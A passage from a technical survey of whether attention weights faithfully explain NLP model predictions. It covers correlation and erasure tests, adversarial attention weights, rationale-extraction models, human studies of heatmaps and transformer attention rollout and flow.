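They take this as proof that an explanation needs a sign, but the missing sign is only one of two reasons attention fails this test. The other is that the input it ranks first often has little influence on the prediction. The third row has no sign either, yet its violation rates are well below those of plain attention, and on AG News it does better than the version with the sign alone. The size of the gradient helps because it changes which input comes first, replacing one that merely has a large weight with one that has a large effect on the prediction, and inputs with large effects tend to support the predicted label.

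Whether a violation is a fault depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. If the shading means only that a word influenced the output, it is correct to shade "good service" in a negative review. But readers usually take the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction, and on Yelp that reading would be wrong for nearly a third of the top-ranked words.

Attention weights have no sign, but this cannot explain the low correlations that Jain and Wallace found, because their gradient and leave-one-out scores had no sign either. It may well be part of the reason attention did poorly against Serrano and Smith's signed gradient ranking.

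### The case for using input attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should want to use attention to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction. That is the aim of most papers in the dispute, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradient methods, leave-one-out and similar techniques were invented for this purpose. They also generally cover the whole computation from input words to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single point in it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, since a developer could simply use gradients if they are good enough to be the standard.

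Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights instead of gradients. A model computes attention weights as part of every prediction, but a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

Bastings and Filippova also distinguish two things that people call gradient importance. The length of the gradient vector at a word measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's embedding changed slightly. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding measures what they call saliency, an estimate of what the word contributed to the output. A model can be highly sensitive at a position even when the word there contributes little.

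Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) compared attention with saliency methods on translation, where people can check which words correspond. The saliency methods matched source words with their translations better than attention did.

The argument from purpose is incomplete, because a method designed to measure the importance of input words may fail to do so. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any one method, and they acknowledge that some give unreliable results and that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs. Neely and colleagues later found that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT produce almost unrelated rankings for DistilBERT, so a developer who gives up attention must still choose between them. In the recursive ROAR test, attention also did better than gradients for the BiLSTM on all five datasets listed earlier. The claim that there is never a reason to prefer attention is therefore too strong,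 though preferring other methods is a sensible default for anyone who wants to know how important the input words are.

They don't object to studying attention for other reasons, such as to find out what a transformer's attention heads do. They also allow that it may help other users with other goals, and mention an experiment in which people finished a task faster when they saw attention weights trained to serve as explanations. More fundamentally, they doubt that any list of scores for single words can fully explain a deep network's prediction.

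### Making the hidden states more distinct

Mohankumar and colleagues tried to repair attention instead of replacing it. They observed that attention weights cannot matter if the hidden states are all alike. In the extreme case, every hidden state is the same vector, and the weighted sum equals that vector whatever the weights are. In the erasure formula, θ · h_t then equals L for every word, so no erasure has any effect.

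They measure the similarity of the hidden states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all n states:

conicity(H) = (1/n) Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄), where h̄ = (1/n) Σ_t h_t

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTM classifiers, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

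Mohankumar and colleagues lowered conicity in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state the part that lies along the mean of the previous states, the same kind of projection INLP uses to erase a property. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture but adds a penalty in training, which maximizes the log-probability of the correct label minus λ · conicity(H), with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The table compares the ordinary and Diversity versions. The Pearson correlation is between attention and gradients, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model that processes each word in isolation before applying attention.

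| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, Diversity | Pearson, ordinary | Pearson, Diversity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, isolated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 78.23 | 76.96 | 75.35 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 42.00 |
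| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 33.20 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 63.07 | 58.19 | 37.40 |

Attention agreed better with gradients on every dataset except SNLI, usually with a small drop in accuracy. The drop was larger on CNN, especially with the Orthogonal LSTM, which scored 54.30 there.

The film reviews are the weakest evidence. On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM is about as accurate as the model that never combines words, so the penalty may just have removed mixing that the task did not need. That would repeat Jain and Wallace's result with their averaging encoder. The first bAbI task is much stronger evidence. A model that treats words in isolation gets only 42% of the answers right, so the Diversity LSTM must still be combining words, yet the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.91.

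Neely and colleagues point out that agreement with gradients, as used in this experiment, is a doubtful measure of success. Mohankumar and colleagues also repeated the test of erasing hidden states in order of attention until the decision flips. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision flipped only after a large fraction of the states had been erased, while the decisions of both new versions flipped much earlier. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decision flipped quickly, because its attention falls on the words of the answer and the model cannot give an answer once those words are erased.

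The weights also moved to more sensible words. Punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp, but the ordinary LSTM gave it 28.6% of its attention, compared with 3.1% for the Diversity LSTM. Annotators preferred the Diversity heatmaps for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews and 62.2% of the SNLI pairs. These results concern plausibility, but they fit the idea that an ordinary LSTM stores a summary of the text at tokens that mean very little themselves, such as full stops.

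High conicity probably doesn't fully explain why attention and gradients diverge. The ordinary LSTM had the same conicity, 0.77, on 20 Newsgroups and on tweets about drug reactions, but in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, tau was about 0.1 on the first and 0.45 on the second. Low conicity also means only that the hidden states point in different directions. An encoder could keep conicity low and still store the evidence from one word at another word's position. The weights would then affect the output, but the heatmap would highlight the wrong words.

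## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second argument, which does not depend on any other measure of importance, is that very different attention weights can give the same prediction. In an IMDB review that concludes "what a waste of time", a heatmap of the attention weights makes "waste" look like the main reason for the negative prediction. Jain and Wallace found a very different set of weights that emphasizes "was" instead. With the same hidden states and output layer, the new weights give the same 0.01 probability of a positive review. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

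Jain and Wallace assume that a set of weights explains a prediction only if very different weights would have changed it. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to this assumption and to the way Jain and Wallace produced the new weights.

### Shuffled weights

The simplest way to change the weights is to shuffle them. Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once per text, reassigned the attention weights to random positions 100 times, and recomputed the output after each shuffle. They measured the median change in output as a total variation distance (TVD). In the three-token example, the six possible orders of the weights give a median change of 0.12. For the IMDB review, the median was 0.006.

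Many other texts also had a small median change, including some in which one word had a large weight. In a heatmap, that word would look like the main reason for the prediction, but moving its weight to other words changed the prediction little.

Some of these changes may be small because the model's prediction is confident, rather than because the weights are unimportant. When a probability is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in the logit barely changes it. Increasing the logit by 0.48 raises a probability of 0.010 to only 0.016, but raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.62. The weights in the IMDB review could therefore affect the logit about as much as those in the three-token example.

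The clearest exception was the Diabetes dataset, where the classifier predicts whether a hospital record has the diagnosis code for diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease, so the probability drops when shuffling takes weight away from those words. The records average 1,858 tokens, so a shuffled weight would rarely land on another such word.

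### Searching for a different heatmap

Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the prediction. They call these adversarial attention weights. For each text, the search looks for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾, …, α⁽ᵏ⁾ to the original weights α that maximize

Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

while keeping the TVD between the new and the original output at or below a limit ε. The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives. The limit was 0.01 for text classification. It was 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD.

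In practice, Jain and Wallace replace the strict limit with a heavy penalty on any TVD above ε. (The printed formula adds this penalty to a quantity that the search maximizes, which would reward violations, so the sign must be a mistake.) After the search, they discard the alternatives that still exceed the limit and report the largest remaining JSD for each text.

For a large share of texts, this JSD was close to its maximum of about 0.69, so the two sets of weights hardly overlapped. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for the search to fail when a single word had most of the original weight. Diabetes was again an exception. The search found only fairly similar alternatives for records that the classifier labeled as diabetic, but very different ones for the rest.

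Some of the alternatives are less troubling than their JSD suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the published alternatives for question answering tend to select another occurrence of the correct word, so the heatmap looks different but still highlights the right answer. In one bAbI example, the question is where Sandra is, and the text states that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden.

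### Why such weights exist

With two labels, the prediction depends only on the logit. In the three-token example, where the hidden states would give logits of 0.5, 3.0 and 0.0 at full weight, new weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ leave the prediction unchanged if they are not negative and

0.5a₁ + 3.0a₂ + 0.0a₃ = 1.067, with a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Many sets of weights meet these conditions. The table shows the original weights and the two most extreme alternatives:

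| Weights | First token | Second token | Third token | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.067 |
| Nothing on the first token | 0 | 0.356 | 0.644 | 1.067 |
| Nothing on the third token | 0.773 | 0.227 | 0 | 1.067 |

In the second row, the token that had the most weight now has none, and the darkest token in the heatmap adds nothing to the logit. The JSD from the original weights is 0.35, about half the maximum.

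A text with T tokens has T − 1 free weights, because the last one must bring the total to 1. Keeping the logit fixed removes one more. For an IMDB review of average length, this leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction. It is always possible to reproduce the prediction with just two tokens, by dividing the weight in the right proportion between one that would give a higher logit at full weight and one that would give a lower logit. More labels add more constraints, which may help explain why, as Wiegreffe and Pinter note, shuffling the weights had more effect on the CNN questions, which have many possible answers.

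Alternative weights thus exist mostly for arithmetic reasons, and their existence is weak evidence about whether the original weights were informative. But the alternatives are constrained. In the example, the second token's weight must stay between 0.227 and 0.356, because no other token can raise the logit to 1.067. A position that provides most of the evidence by itself has to keep some weight, as the key words in the diabetic records probably do.

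When several positions carry the same evidence, attention weight can move between them without changing the prediction. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" can carry information from "waste", so both heatmaps of the IMDB review might depend on the same word.

### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing, but not the argument from alternative weights. They think attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one. Similarly, a student's course mark might be a weighted average of her marks for an essay, an exam and a project. Many other weightings would give her the same course mark, but the teacher still used the official one.

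The analogy also supports part of Jain and Wallace's argument. If the student got 70 for all three parts, the weighting made no difference to her mark, so citing the exam's large weight as the reason for her 70 would be misleading. Shuffling the weights is a better test for this than an adversarial search, because shuffling usually leaves the mark the same only when the weighting matters little. An adversarial search can find a different weighting that gives the same mark even when the weighting matters a great deal.

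Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so it does not set the weights freely. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights for each text separately and did not show that any trained model would produce the new ones. They acknowledge that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the attention mechanism's own parameters. They also accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but hold that a model should then highlight all of them.

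### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that account for the rest of the model, and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers with two labels. They measured performance with the F1 score for the positive class, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts that the classifier labels positive.

In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers that give every hidden state the same weight. If these do as well as ordinary classifiers on a task, the task is a poor one for testing whether attention explains predictions. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a dataset about types of anemia, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes. It fell by less than 0.01 on SST and on both news datasets, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. They therefore dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. Like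 the retraining experiments with GloVe, this test shows what the task requires, which may differ from what a particular classifier uses.

Another test measured how much attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and compared their attention weights on the same texts. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on Diabetes they varied widely for records without the disease. This makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different alternative weights for those records. It is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any one model's heatmap.

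A third test reused the attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately, with no access to its neighbours. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four sources of weights, including an adversarial model that they trained for their final test. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
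|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. On SST and IMDb, it did far worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. Anemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a less extreme adversary and partly to the dataset's skew towards positive examples.

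These results are good evidence that trained attention tends to pick out words that predict the label, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM based its own predictions on those words. The BiLSTM also reads the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights could pass on some of what it learned from context. For example, it might give more weight to positive words in reviews it has already recognized as positive.

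### A model with a misleading heatmap

In the final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. For each text, training minimizes

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model and b the original, ŷ is a model's output, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the one-directional measure from which JSD is built. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights different. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to produce one set of parameters that works for every text.

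The table compares three settings for each dataset. In the first, λ is 0, so the new model only imitates the original's predictions. The second is the setting with the best F1 among those with a JSD above 0.4, and the third is the one with the largest JSD or very close to it. Each cell gives the average JSD from the original weights, followed by F1:

| Dataset | Imitation only | Different weights | Most different weights |
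|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098, 0.779 | 0.409, 0.775 | 0.693, 0.645 |
| Anemia | 0.056, 0.936 | 0.481, 0.942 | 0.693, 0.872 |
| SST | 0.075, 0.816 | 0.514, 0.823 | 0.653, 0.811 |
| IMDb | 0.043, 0.906 | 0.405, 0.906 | 0.691, 0.888 |

Moderately different weights did not lower F1. On IMDb, even weights with almost no overlap with the originals lowered F1 by only about 0.02. The weights were much harder to manipulate on Diabetes, in line with Jain and Wallace's results. The average TVD there was still only 0.067, but four fifths of the test records are negative, so the average can hide large changes on the positive ones.

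Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasize that, for the same difference in weights, their trained adversary had to change the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's search did. They call the earlier results a considerable exaggeration. In one IMDb example, Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

But the trained adversary also strengthens Jain and Wallace's case in one respect. The IMDb adversary had an F1 of 0.905, while the simpler model reached only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary must have carried the evidence to positions whose own words are of little use, so a heatmap of its weights would mislead anyone who read it as a list of important words. However, the adversary is a different model from the original, so this does not prove that the original's heatmap is misleading too.

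Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such adversaries exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and that anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" should therefore be cautious. They also find the exclusivity premise reasonable if the aim is to understand how the model as a whole links inputs to outputs. If the aim is only a plausible rationale, they reject the premise and recommend asking people instead, which neither paper did. Researchers have since trained models to put little attention on words the models rely on, and *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that the resulting weights misled people.

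### What people get from heatmaps

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) has the most sweeping title of the human studies. It used photographs of birds rather than text, and none of its five "attention based" methods, LIME and four other ways of making heatmaps over images, displays attention weights. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier work suggested that such heatmaps match feature importance there, so they could test whether even faithful heatmaps help people.

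They divided 180 people with no background in machine learning into nine groups. One group saw only the classifier's predictions. Five also saw heatmaps, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how important a concept like stripes was or what change to the image would have changed the answer. Participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right.

People who saw explanations based on concepts or changes to the image did significantly better than those who saw no explanation, but people who saw heatmaps did not. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average usefulness rating was between 1.5 and 2.1 for the heatmaps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the other explanations. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how understandable or accurate they found the explanations. The study is evidence against using heatmaps to communicate with non-experts, but it cannot show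 whether attention weights over text are faithful.

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study type, with help from the transformer XLNet. The interface showed XLNet's prediction and highlighted words in the abstract according to the model's real attention weights. These weights came from the last layer and were averaged over its heads. After each article, the experts rated the highlights and the predicted probability from 1 to 5.

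The highlights got low ratings. Shading the background of each word did best for systematic reviews, with a mean of 2.58, while bars under the words scored about 1.6 to 1.8 for every type of article. The predicted probability scored above 4 throughout. XLNet's average F1 was 0.97, so the experts may have had little reason to look beyond its answer. The study is weak evidence at most, because it had only five participants and collected ratings instead of measuring whether the highlights improved their decisions.

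People can also misread a heatmap that is entirely faithful. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features such as a word's length affect readers' judgements of how important the word was, even though the shading communicates importance directly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the shading of neighbouring words also affects these judgements.

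### Classifiers that see only the selected words

Another response to the dispute is to build a classifier that cannot use the words outside its explanation. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. The selector takes in the whole text and selects some of its words, called the rationale. The predictor receives only those words, whereas an attention mechanism gives every word at least a little weight.

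To predict the ratings in beer reviews, Lei and colleagues minimized

(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selecting and skipping)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours unbroken phrases. Keeping or dropping a word is a discrete choice with no gradient, so training draws a few random selections of words for each review and makes the ones with a lower loss more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to mark the right words in advance.

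In one review, the rationale for the appearance rating was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Overall, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% of a similar number of words chosen by attention weight. For smell, the figures were 95.1% and 88.4%. This comparison measures plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is that the design prevents the predictor from using any words except the selected ones.

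The two networks are hard to train together, and results vary from run to run. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score each word by attention or gradients.
2. Keep only the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
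3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful, because the guarantee covers only the new classifier. The table gives F1 averaged over the labels for the best version of each method and for a classifier that reads everything. Evidence Inference is about the results of clinical trials, and the task in MultiRC is to decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true.

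| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The loss from discarding most of the text is small except on SST, where sentences average only 17 words. Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 texts per dataset from the extracts. People classified 92% of film reviews correctly from unbroken passages chosen by FRESH, compared with 84% from random passages of the same length. On MultiRC they got 69% and 65% right, so the extracts were barely more informative to people than random ones.

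### Why the selection stays unexplained

The guarantee applies to the predictor but not to the selector, which is an ordinary neural network that takes the whole text as input. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the selector chose a particular extract or how the predictor uses it.

This gap matters because the selector may in effect make the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a selector that first determines the label and then encodes it in the choice of words, for example by selecting from the beginning of a text for one label and from the end for another. The predictor then only has to decode the label. They call this a Trojan explanation. The selected words are the predictor's only input, but their meaning has nothing to do with the prediction.

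To see whether such signals exist, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB, where chance is 50%, it guessed 69.1% of decisions correctly for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't show that the predictor uses it. Some of the information could come from the reviews themselves, if writers of positive and negative reviews tend to state their verdicts in different places.

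A sensible-looking rationale can also hide the selector's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and passes on only "disappointed". The predictor then labels the review negative because of "disappointed", which seems reasonable to a reader. But the selector would not have chosen that word without "Iran", and the rationale doesn't show this bias.

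*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a real rationale that consists of a single full stop, for a beer review with a positive appearance rating. As in the earlier example of commas and full stops, the predictor can learn to treat full stops as a sign of a positive rating if the selector picks them more often in positive reviews. Liu, Niu and colleagues describe their example as cherry-picked.

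They also trained a predictor on a random tenth of the words in each review, and it classified about 95% of its training examples correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58% of the same fragments correctly, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized its training fragments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that selectors create misleading signals in practice. To discourage such signals, Liu, Niu and colleagues train a third network to find selections that push the predictor towards the wrong label, and train the predictor to give uncertain predictions on those selections.

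Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first predicts from the whole text, a selector then picks out words as evidence for the prediction, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. The selector cannot influence the prediction because it runs afterwards. But the final check shows only that the words are sufficient for the prediction, and the word "did" passed the same kind of test for the Tesla question.

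## Attention across the layers of a transformer

Most classifiers in the dispute so far compute a single set of attention weights per text. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a weight for every pair of positions. A 128-token text therefore has about 2.4 million weights, and anyone drawing a heatmap must choose which to show. Each weight determines only part of what the next layer receives, and after the first layer it applies to a vector that already combines information from several tokens.

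### Queries, keys, values and the residual connection

A transformer layer starts with one hidden state x_j for each position j. Each head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The scaled dot product of position i's query and position j's key gives a score, and a softmax over position i's scores gives the weights α_ij. Here every position has its own query, so a head produces a square table of weights, where row i shows how much position i takes from each position.

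The weights multiply the values, not the hidden states themselves. After a further multiplication by the head's output matrix, the value of position j becomes a vector f(x_j). The layer adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the hidden state that was already there. With a single head, and leaving out the rescaling steps known as normalization, the result is

x_i + Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

The first term is the residual connection. It carries position i's own hidden state forward even if α_ii is 0, so attention weights understate how much of its own state a position keeps. With several heads, the layer adds one attention-weighted sum per head. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's hidden state separately and adds the result to that state.

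BERT classifies a text from the final-layer hidden state of an extra classification token at the start. Models that generate text, such as Llama, predict the next token from the final-layer hidden state at the last position. In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

### How mixed the hidden states become

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They took the derivative of each hidden state with respect to each input vector and divided its norm by the sum of the norms for all the input tokens. On texts averaging 58 tokens, the input token at the same position as the hidden state had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

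The final share is still well above the average of 1.7% per token. In the first three layers a position's own token was always the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

These shares measure sensitivity, in Bastings and Filippova's sense, rather than how much of a word a vector contains. A learned linear map followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same text still identified the original token for 93% of last-layer hidden states. A hidden state can therefore retain enough information to identify its own word while depending mostly on other words. The word labels on a late-layer heatmap aren't arbitrary, but they leave out most of what each vector depends on.

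### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights. The output for all positions is the product AT, where A is the table of weights and T has one row, f(x_j), for each token. Every f(x_j) comes from a value of only 64 numbers in BERT-base, so the rows of T span at most 64 dimensions. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some combination of the rows must cancel out. Let ã be the coefficients of such a combination, so that ãT = 0. Adding ã to a row a of the attention table then changes the weights but not the output:

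(a + ã)T = aT

The new weights must also be positive and sum to 1, like any softmax output. They sum to 1 only if the coefficients in ã sum to 0, which removes one more dimension. A text of 128 tokens still leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent ways to change each row. The original softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive.

Suppose three tokens have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give an output of 2, so the second token can have most of the weight or none without changing the output. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for a one-layer classifier preserved only the prediction, whereas these preserve the head's whole output, so the change in weights cannot affect any later part of the network.

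The proof applies only to texts with more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, and it doesn't show that the alternative weights differ much from the originals. With weights of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) in the example, the third weight must stay between 0.970 and 0.985 to keep the output the same. As Brunner and colleagues acknowledge, the weights of a sharply focused head can therefore change only slightly.

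The proof also assumes that the model can set the weights freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors also restricts the weights. Every score is a dot product of a query and a key, so keys with few dimensions rule out many of the weight tables that the proof allows. One of the paper's proposals is to give the value vectors as many dimensions as the hidden states, which would raise BERT-base's limit from 64 tokens to 768.

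Brunner and colleagues' remedy is effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. On Wikipedia passages, effective and raw attention were identical up to 64 tokens and then diverged as passages got longer. But in the three-token example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that produce the output, whatever weights the model used. They sum to 0.86 here, and in other cases some are negative, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that is a probability distribution. Effective attention is useful for finding large weights that don't affect the output, but it doesn't recover the weights the model used.

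### Counting the length of the value vector

A large attention weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the sum. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of each position's contribution, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the weight α_ij alone. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.2.

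The change matters most for separator tokens, which mark the end of each passage in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that many heads put large weights on separators, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that this was a way of doing nothing: a head puts its weight on the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. Kobayashi and colleagues reanalysed the same 992 Wikipedia sequences and found that the separators contributed little despite their large weights. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed value shows how the two cancel:

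| Token | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Ordinary words showed no such cancellation. Vector lengths were usually within about 22% of a head's average, but common words tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. A heatmap of raw weights therefore exaggerates the contribution of common words such as "the".

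In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths also gave cleaner word alignments than weights did. The meaning of a heatmap can depend greatly on the layer. In one example, when the model had just received "a" as input and was about to produce "student", early layers focused on "ein", the source of "a", and later layers focused on "Schüler", the source of "student".

A vector's length does not indicate its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has no effect if later layers do not use its direction.

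### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with the mixing of tokens by following the weights back through the layers. Their attention rollout averages the heads in each layer and represents the residual connection by averaging the result with the identity matrix I, which keeps each position exactly as it was:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

It then multiplies the tables Â of successive layers. Take a model with two tokens and two layers, where each row lists the weights on the first and second positions:

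| | Attention, first row | Attention, second row | Averaged with identity, first row | Averaged with identity, second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The first position in layer 2 draws 0.55 from its own earlier state, of which 0.9 came from token 1. It draws 0.45 from the second position's state, of which 0.3 came from token 1. Its total for token 1 is

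0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63

In the raw layer 2 heatmap, the first position has a weight of only 0.1 on token 1, but rollout gives that token the larger share.

Attention flow uses the same tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the maximum flow from a position back to a token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the first position to token 1, one route carries 0.55 and the other 0.3, for a total flow of 0.85. The flow to token 2 is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The two flows can add up to more than 1 because the method computes each one separately.

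Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". For comparison, they used a form of leave-one-out that replaces each word with a token for an unknown word. The table shows its mean rank correlation with the attention-based scores for the classification token:

| Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
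|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow were both far better than raw weights. But raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as rollout over all six layers, so the advantage over the best raw heatmap is small. Both methods also did poorly on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Over 100 texts, the correlation with gradients in its last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

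### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) emphasize in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it omits the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward networks. A separator token with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector therefore counts in full. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although the actual vectors can have very different lengths.

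In the two-token example, the split affects the apparent route more than the total. Without the identity matrix, the first position would get 0.62 from token 1, with 0.54 of that coming through the second position. With the identity matrix, it gets 0.63, with 0.495 of that coming through the first position.

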